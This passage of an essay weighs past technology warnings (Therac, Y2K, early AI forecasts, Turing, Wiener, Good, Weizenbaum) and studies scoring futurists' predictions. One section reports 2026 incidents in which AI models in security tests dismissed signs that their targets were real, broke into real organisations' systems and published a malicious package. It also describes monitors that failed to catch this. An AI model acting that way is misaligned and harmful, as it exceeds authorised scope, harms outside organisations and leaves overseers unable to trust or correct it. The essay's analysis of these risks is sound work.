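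An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming fault as the Tyler machine, but its hardware locks blew fuses and nobody was hurt. The comparison is close to an experiment and suggests that an independent check matters more than finding every error. The officers at NORAD had such a check in their radars and satellites. The operator in Tyler had only the machine's own screen, because on the day of the first overdose the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

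### The year 2000 fault

To save memory, programmers stored years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. Such a program would treat 2000 as 1900. If it subtracted 65 from 00 to find the age of someone born in 1965, it would get minus 65 instead of 35. Nobody could seriously deny that the fault existed, but people disagreed about how many programs contained it and what would happen when those programs failed.

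Bob Bemer, an IBM programmer who helped create the standard computer code for letters and numbers, ran into the two-digit year problem in 1958 while working on family-history records. He published warnings in 1971 and 1979. Few people acted on them, since memory was expensive and most programmers assumed that someone would replace their programs long before 2000. In 1984 Jerome and Marilyn Murray published *Computers in Crisis*, a book on the fault and how to repair it. The Social Security Administration began work on its systems in 1989, but most organisations waited until the mid-1990s.

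In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager published an article about the Year 2000 bug titled "Doomsday 2000", and over the next few years other people predicted power cuts, bank failures and worse. Some families stored food. Estimates of the worldwide cost of fixing the bug ran from $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. These figures are rough, partly because many firms took the opportunity to buy new computers they would have needed soon anyway.

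Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States temporarily lost some spy-satellite data. In the north of England, a hospital laboratory's computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and staff did not notice for months. More than 150 of the women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

**There is evidence that repairs averted the harm.** Programmers set clocks forward on test systems, watched programs fail, and then got them to work by correcting them, which is direct evidence that the repairs removed real faults. Date errors that nobody had looked for had already caused damage. At the end of 1996, computers controlling an aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down because their software did not allow for the 366th day of a leap year. The Sheffield laboratory's mistake shows what a missed fault could do. A bank or pension office with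 millions of wrong records would have faced similar trouble on a far larger scale.

The economist John Quiggin pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing for the Y2K bug late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, yet got through the new year with few problems. He added that many small firms and schools in the richer countries had also done little and had been fine. The case against the warnings is that if disaster had been close, it should have struck the places that had not prepared.

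Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on old, custom-written programs, received corrected software from foreign manufacturers who had already paid for the work, and could learn from the early starters which equipment was safe. All of this is plausible, so low spending within a country is a poor measure of how many repairs reached it. These points explain the small firms less well. Many of them waited for something to break and then fixed it, which was cheap if the fault only put the wrong date on an invoice.

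The comparison weakens the larger warnings more than it weakens Bemer's. If date faults in control equipment had been about to cause a general breakdown, Russia was a likely place for it to happen, but its old power stations and telephone exchanges kept running. The lack of a breakdown there does not show that an American bank could safely have left its ledgers alone, because the bank's own tests had shown errors.

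So "averted" is probably the right verdict for the large record-keeping systems Bemer had in mind, and "failed" for the forecasts of social collapse. Much of the money spent checking lifts, small office computers and household devices was probably wasted. Organisations often couldn't know which checks were unnecessary until they had made them, which excuses some but not all of the waste.

### Who gave the warnings

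Ware, Parnas and Bemer, along with most of the Air Force panel, worked on the kinds of system they criticised. They could usually point to an existing problem, such as a successful break-in or an incorrect sum. Parnas could not examine the missile shield, which had not been built, but he could cite faults found in other military software during field use. Ware had the least evidence in 1967, but tiger teams supplied it within five years.

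The warnings were also limited in scope. The 1970 task force said which systems it thought technology could and could not protect. Parnas objected to software that nobody could test realistically, and he continued to work on military programs that people could test. Bemer even gave a date for the problem he warned about. None of these warnings depended on a machine pursuing a goal of its own.

Limits like these make a warning easier to act on. An owner can keep secret files off an open network, or rewrite a program to store years as four digits. Such limits also make it easier to see when a warning goes beyond its evidence, as the year 2000 warning did once people moved from predicting faulty ledgers to predicting the end of the electricity supply.

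## Warnings that intelligent machines would escape control

Ware, Parnas and Bemer worried that computers would break or let intruders in. A few mathematicians and computer scientists of the same period worried that even a computer that worked well, if it could learn and plan, might do things its owners did not want, and that the owners might be unable to stop it.

People who look back on this warning often judge two claims together, one about when machines would match people at thinking and one about what would go wrong if they did. A writer can be badly wrong about the timing and still right about the danger, since a danger from intelligent machines cannot appear before the machines do.

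The forecasts of when intelligent machines would arrive and the warnings that they would escape control also came largely from different people. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, whose forecasts failed most famously, were enthusiasts who offered their dates as good news. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who gave the gravest warnings, were vague about dates or declined to give any. Only the mathematician I. J. Good seriously offered both a date and a warning. Most of the period's failed AI forecasts were therefore optimistic promises, and they count for little against the people who raised alarms.

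### When machines would match people

Luke Muehlhauser traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), which he wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. He put the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and found that later writers commonly exaggerate how much hype there was.

Simon said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Friends of Wiener who worked on chess programs picked an easier target than Simon and admitted more doubt about the date. They told him around 1959 that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years, and the program Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, just inside their range.

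In 1960, Simon forecast that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People who quote this usually leave out the surrounding sentences, where he said that people and machines would divide work according to comparative advantage. He expected people to keep jobs that involve rough and varied surroundings, some kinds of unfamiliar problems, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it less clear that Simon was predicting human-level machines.

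That reading is probably too generous. People would keep a comparative advantage even over human-level machines, so the passage is compatible with the plain meaning of "any work". Machines could not do most human work by 1980. Simon's economic forecast was much more accurate, since it roughly matches the polarisation of jobs after 1980.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The writer, Brad Darrach, greatly exaggerated what a robot called Shakey could do, misspelt its name and called Turing "Ronald", so his quotations deserve little trust. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that success might take anything from four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this view before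 1981. Minsky was too optimistic even if *Life* misquoted him, since he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, kept changing his forecast of when intelligent machines would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or until between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that a machine far beyond any human mind was more likely than not before 2000. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had moved 16 years later since 1962, and his last range ended in 2004.

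The best evidence of what the wider field expected is a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI were asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a summary according to which almost all of them expected it to take more than 20 years. That doesn't fit the 27%, unless the summary leaves out people who answered exactly "20 years".

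On these figures, nearly three-quarters of the respondents avoided the mistake that people now attribute to the whole field. Those who chose 20 to 50 years were also too early, though perhaps not by much, since their range ended in 2022. The survey did not measure how confident the respondents were.

Most early papers on AI gave no forecast, so the famous predictions are a poor sample of opinion. Forecasts also became rare after the early 1970s. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. The commercial boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring orders for computers. The scarcity of forecasts is evidence against the popular idea that experts have always said intelligent machines were twenty years away.

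### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that researchers had solved some simplified problems and wrongly assumed that the same methods would solve the rest. He thought people grasp what matters in a situation without working through a list of rules, so programs built from explicit rules would stop making progress on language, pattern recognition and everyday problems.

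AI research did stall. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to accept that their problem was much harder than they had thought. Muehlhauser (2016) expected to find Dreyfus's report weak, but after reading it he judged Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

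Dreyfus wrongly treated the limits of rule-based programs as limits of digital computers. Digital computers now translate, recognise faces and hold conversations by learning from examples. He also underrated the methods he was attacking. He had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a conventional chess program beat him.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similar doubts but ruled out less. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. This fairly describes the artificial neural networks behind today's AI, although they run on ordinary chips. He expected no spectacular results from brain-like designs for a decade or two. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who spent under 15 hours on the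 subject in those years, mostly talking to optimists, might have believed the optimists, but that someone who studied it seriously for 40 hours would have come closer to Shannon's view.

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has 30 options at each step, there are 810,000 possible sequences after four steps and over 24 million after five, so a method that works on a toy problem can fail completely on a real one. Lighthill saw value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the attempt to build general intelligence, which was supposed to connect the two. His report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

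Lighthill described the AI of 1973 accurately, but he wrongly expected automation and brain research to separate and the general project to fade. Anyone who took his advice would have been right for decades, but unprepared when engineers made the combinatorial explosion manageable in many tasks. They did this by using networks loosely modelled on the brain to learn which options were worth considering.

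### Turing and Wiener on the danger

Turing warned in 1951 that machines might escape human control, in a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* and in a talk on BBC radio. He argued that once machines could learn, they would probably soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said in the lecture that we should expect them to take control at some stage. On the radio he suggested that people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He called the danger remote, but thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

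Turing's shorter-term forecasts were mixed. In 1950 he predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner about 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. This came true, but late. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, questioners took one chatbot for the human 73% of the time. In 1952 he said a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance in a contest with no questions barred.

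Turing did not explain why a clever machine would end up in control. Nine years later, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described how a machine could cause serious harm even if it had no desires of its own.

Wiener disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was an IBM program that played draughts. It reviewed its past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the method of learning but could no longer foresee the program's play.

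He then warned that a machine pursues the purpose it has, which may only resemble the purpose its owner has in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. A machine that directs nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, because there could never be enough real wars. If the games' scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

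The second problem is speed. People can limit the harm from a mistaken purpose if they notice it in time, but a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener compared the machine's owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An off switch likewise doesn't help an owner who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener therefore wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

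Wiener also compared machines to slaves, as he had when he wrote about unemployment, and argued that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. This argument is weaker, because a slave has interests of his own before anybody gives him an order, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. He denied that a machine has a will, arguing that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. A program might rewrite its own rules, or even design a better machine, but only after someone had told it how to proceed. Samuel thought a machine could never have wishes of its own, however elaborately it carried out human ones.

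Samuel was right that his program did not want to win the way a person does. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing what he asked. Samuel therefore answered the comparison with slaves much better than he answered the argument about purposes.

Samuel also made an exception for networks of artificial nerve cells. He accepted that they might be unpredictable, and so possibly dangerous, because nobody would know their internal connections. The largest ones in 1960 were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he saw no threat in them, but he said people would have to reconsider the question if such machines became practical. They have since become practical, so it is doubtful how far his refutation applies to current AI.

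### What happened in tests in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents that bear on this dispute. All four occurred in security exercises that required a model to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

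Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also misbehaved. They tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish the task. Researchers reran the most serious case from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. In these reruns, the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable.

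These incidents fit Wiener's account closely. The models pursued the stated goal well past what the people who set it wanted. The main obstacle to stopping them was a lack of information, as with Wiener's ataxia patient, rather than speed. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work, long enough for a person to step in. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it at least six months later.

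Some of the evidence supports Samuel's side too. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other AI agents or tried to hide what they had done. People had also told the models to attack a target, switched off the usual safeguards for the test, and left the connection open. Someone who agrees with Samuel could call this a series of human mistakes.

That explanation is incomplete. Nobody instructed the models to dismiss evidence, and Anthropic searched its training methods for why they did so but found no single cause. Also, not every such incident depends on a faulty connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a model internet access for a security test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

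Four incidents are very few compared with the roughly 481 million records of model activity that Anthropic eventually searched, but most of those records probably gave the model no similar opportunity. When researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the worst-behaved model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The number of incidents may therefore be small more because the situation rarely came up than because the models avoided harm when it did. The simulation results are hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

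Wiener's warning has held up as a description of the way capable machines go wrong, and Anthropic's own testing before release did not reveal how serious the problem was. His worst case, in which a machine wins its game at the cost of national survival, remains an open question. The harm in these incidents was limited, and the models stayed within a narrow task. A catastrophe would require either a similar fault where much more was at stake and safeguards failed, or future systems that pursued aims of their own and concealed them. The incidents make the first easier to imagine but provide little evidence either way about the second.

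Anthropic was judging its own products, though much of what it reported was unflattering. It has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he didn't say how they could make sure it was docile.

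The argument also needs an assumption about speed, because machines that can improve machines might do so at an accelerating, steady or slowing pace. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will take less than two years in total, which is an explosion. If every redesign takes a year, because better designers face harder problems, progress is steady. If each takes longer than the last, progress slows down.

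Good's predicted dates were wrong, but the process he described has started, with people still involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. According to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and took part in more than 90% of it. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

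AI could do a share of the work without speeding up the whole, because the human part could still limit the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at speed directly. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

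The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Good's explosion requires the acceleration itself to keep growing. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Good's first step has happened, decades late, but it is not yet clear whether an explosion will follow, because one doubling of speed is also consistent with a single large gain that later levels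 off.

It is also undecided whether his condition about docility holds, and the incidents in the security tests are relevant to that question. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic report warns that if AI systems built their successors without people, rare faults in their behaviour could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

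### Weizenbaum and the surrender of judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried more that people would give machines control than that machines would take it. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients.

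In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life. He concluded that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as judge or psychiatrist, even if computers could do them. No record of accurate verdicts or successful treatments could refute this, because it is a moral claim about who should make the choice.

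He also made the testable claim that organisations were coming to depend on programs that nobody fully understood, and that people were ceasing to feel responsible for the results. The dependence is now plain in the supervision of AI. KSL reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action before it went ahead, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one action in 47,000. If people spent ten seconds on each decision, the work would take more than 11,000 of them, working eight hours a day without a day off, so machines must be doing nearly all of it.

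Anthropic likewise used Claude to read the 9.2 million records that its search for further incidents had flagged. Supervising so many agents in any other way would be hard, and the company says that its newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the four incidents. But another kind of automated monitor that it tried, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

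Weizenbaum was right about the dependence. It is harder to tell from one company whether people also feel less responsible, and Anthropic did investigate these failures and publish its findings.

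## Studies that score old forecasts

People remember Herbert Simon's chess forecast because it failed, so famous examples like his are a poor guide to how well people usually predict technology. Several researchers have collected sets of old forecasts and scored every one. The share they found correct ranges from 3% to 89%. Differences in skill explain some of that range, but much of it comes from which forecasters each study included and the scoring rules it used.

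Forecasts about computing have done better than most. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century in their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*. Fewer than half arrived in time. In computers and communication about 80% did, while every other field scored below about 50%.

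*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The judges gave some of their best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap worldwide communication, and their worst ratings to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

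Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend a visible trend. His 80% figure is rough because he sorted 100 forecasts into nine fields, an average of about 11 each. In a field of that size, changing two verdicts would move the score by nearly 20 points.

But a second sample shows the same gap. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

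It seems possible to foresee computing technology decades ahead, although the argument from past false alarms often depends on the belief that nobody can do this for any technology. Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence were an exception, probably because forecasters had no steady trend to extend, and many predicted it far too early.

### Whose forecasts to mark

The best-known recent study is Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. In response, he asked the research group Arb to check predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of the genre.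 They were famous for their stories, so he hoped to avoid picking people who were famous for being right.

Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Among predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky rounds Heinlein's figure up to about 35%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

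One reader doubted that Karnofsky had escaped the selection problem, because novelists whose imagined futures soon look ridiculous may never become classics. The Big Three could therefore be better forecasters than most writers of their time. That is possible, although Heinlein's score suggests that the selection effect is weak.

The engineer Dan Luu, who made the count of one AI critic's mistakes that Bregman cites, also tried to choose forecasters without regard to their success. In 2022 Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others made predictions too vague or too far ahead to score.

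Nobody on the list did well, so Luu added people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine forecasts right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave few dates, but Luu considers their internal memos uncannily accurate about the coming importance of the web browser. He concluded that people predict badly when they know a subject only superficially and apply one big idea to everything, and that people who know a subject deeply can do reasonably well.

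Luu did not conclude that long-range prediction is impossible, but his evidence that some people predict well is weaker than his evidence that the futurists predicted badly. He admits that he chose the good predictors from memory, and one of them, Yegge, was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. Some of the difference between Yegge and the futurists may come from this shorter span rather than from what he knew.

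### One forecast, two marks

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this prediction wrong. A reader publicly objected that Heinlein wrote it eight years before the first satellite, and that space travel did come soon.

If the forecast is scored exactly as worded, Heinlein was right. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, 12 years after the forecast, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, both well within fifty years.

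If forecasts are scored by what the author meant, Heinlein was wrong. The person who had collected the data replied that the line comes from a scene in which a couple discuss an elderly aunt who lives on the Moon, and the husband tells his wife that she will go there too when she is as old and frail. Heinlein was therefore describing travel for ordinary people, which did not exist by 1999. After finding the passage in a copy of the book, the reader largely accepted this interpretation.

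The second rule is better here because the context is clear, but someone has to read the context to apply it. In the same exchange, the reader pointed out a mistake in Heinlein's favour: Arb had given him credit for predicting that one continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft. The reader thought the prediction was simply wrong, and the data collector agreed to downgrade it to ambiguous.

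Heinlein had 19 predictions right and 41 wrong, so changing the space-travel prediction from wrong to right raises his score only from 32% to 33%. Ten such changes would raise it to 48%, ahead of both Asimov and Clarke. A scorer who consistently reads predictions loosely or strictly can therefore change the ranking, even if each decision is defensible.

The treatment of near misses has a similar effect. Karnofsky left them out of his percentages, but Luu argues that a near miss is still a miss. Counting them as misses lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35% and Clarke's from 47% to 40%, while counting them as hits would raise both to about 55%. Luu also objects that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would not have scored at all.

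In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Jonny Spicer tested whether an AI model could extract and mark the predictions in one Asimov article. The model found ten of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave seven of those ten the same mark. This agreement slightly overstates how well the method works, because the model had generally marked more harshly than Arb until Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring its marks closer to Arb's.

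### Marking Kurzweil

People scoring Kurzweil's forecasts can reach very different results. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Kurzweil counted 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them from true to false. He repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions.

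| Marker | Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94%, including "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | About 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list, with various dates | 7% |

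Kurzweil's score was high partly because he interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted eyeglass displays that project images into the eye. When a critic said this had not happened, he replied that such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* presents them as part of everyday life, so few readers in 1999 would have taken him to mean a handful of prototypes. Other futurists also grade themselves generously. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, which scores forecasts by its writer's own group, rates 66% of them correct and a further 22% essentially correct.

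Splitting a forecast into separate statements can also raise the forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list has this as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two even though the important part of his forecast had failed.

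Luu and Karnofsky disagree about the 2019 results. Karnofsky used the total of the volunteers' ratings, 52% of which were flatly "false" and about 12% "true". Luu calls that total meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. He averaged the ratings for each statement instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true".

Luu's method makes Kurzweil's record look worse than it should. Averaging pulls disputed statements towards the middle of the scale, so fewer count as clear failures as well as clear successes. By the same method, only 32 of the 105 statements (30%) come out as "false". Luu's objection to the totals is fairly minor here, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement. By either method, Kurzweil did much worse at 20 years than his own score for ten years suggests, and false statements clearly outnumbered true ones.

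### Late arrivals

Studies can count a forecast that comes true after its date as a success, a failure or something in between. Albright's judges rated such forecasts "not yet", which was worth 3 on their five-point scale. A forecast needed an average of 2 or lower to pass, so late ones failed. A single "not yet" could also fail a forecast that the other judges said had come true. If seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. It would have passed if one of the seven had given it a 1 instead.

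Kott and Perconti were more generous. They counted a technology as available if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, or if someone was selling it or using it experimentally. No army had to have adopted it widely. They also removed their forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", which works against the forecasters. They report three results for the same 81 statements:

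- The average mark was 0.76.
- 81% of the statements were at least half right.
- 89% pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active.

The last of these measures is too easy to pass. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. Arb marked this wrong. Yet his forecast of fusion power would pass, because fusion research has advanced and governments still pay for it. Passing can show that a forecaster chose a sensible direction for research, but not that anyone should have expected the technology by the stated date.

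At the other extreme is a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise. Fye's team passed a forecast only if the event happened within a set margin of the predicted year, equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would pass only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years or less passed, but only 14% of longer ones. The wide gap between 14% and 76% arises partly because Fye's team tested whether forecasters knew when something would happen, while Kott and Perconti tested whether the thing forecast existed by a deadline.

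For old alarms, the date often matters less than the direction, since a harm that arrives ten years late is still a harm. A strict deadline counts every forecast that was merely early as a failure. But a forecaster shouldn't get credit for an event that happened for unrelated reasons. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were false in 2019 but looked true in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic. Armstrong had sensibly told his volunteers to judge the predictions against conditions in 2019.

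Forecasters can prevent some of these arguments by giving dates in advance. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. He marks them himself every year (Brooks, 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*). He therefore has the same conflict of interest as Kurzweil, but readers can check his marks against fixed dates.

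### Easy forecasts and overconfident ones

A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu points out that Caplan wins mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. In 2008, for example, Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by one month.

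This is a good way to win bets, but someone who uses it will not predict a big change until the change is nearly certain. Someone who dismisses every alarm can likewise build an excellent record without knowing anything about the danger in question, because dramatic events are rare. But some doubters do have poor records, as Ed Zitron does on AI.

Arb tried to account for difficulty by rating each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. On the harder predictions, rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, and Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong. Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong, so many of his successes were easy ones, such as predicting that there would be no time travel. The ratings are guesses about what people found obvious decades ago, and a forecast that came true tends to look more obvious afterwards.

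Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Of these, 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. The sample is too small to say much about the three writers, but it suggests that reasonably thoughtful people sometimes foresee surprising things.

Forecasters have been worse at judging how often they would be right. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds from about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given the items on the main list odds above 83%. If so, they were far too confident, since about 45% of those items came true.

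The forecasters were much less overconfident about computing, where they were right about 80% of the time. A reader in 1967 who gave every forecast in the book a 50% chance of coming true would have been about right overall, but too sceptical about computers.

### From machines to harm

These studies mostly score forecasts of what technology would do, such as "pervasive business use of computers", rather than warnings. A forecaster can predict a technology correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. Kahn and Wiener foresaw the office computer but wrongly expected much shorter working hours. Dixon was roughly right in 1998 that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

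A hit rate from these studies is therefore not a base rate for alarms. A warning usually depends on more conditions than a technology forecast does: the machine has to exist, people have to use it in a certain way, and that use has to cause the harm. That should make warnings less accurate on average. But a warning can also fail because people listened to it, and the forecaster would get no credit for that under any of these scoring rules.

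The studies also leave out developments that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a serious limitation of their own work, since an army can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it predicted that never arrived. A missed danger such as the Therac-25 overdoses would not appear in any of these scores.

A few of the marked statements concern harm. Kurzweil predicted that privacy would still be a major political issue in 2019, with nearly every move a person made recorded in a database somewhere. Armstrong's volunteers rated this the second most accurate of the 105 statements, behind the prediction that an underclass would still exist. Both predicted that problems already visible in 1999 would continue, so they are better evidence that existing harms persist than that forecasters can foresee new ones.

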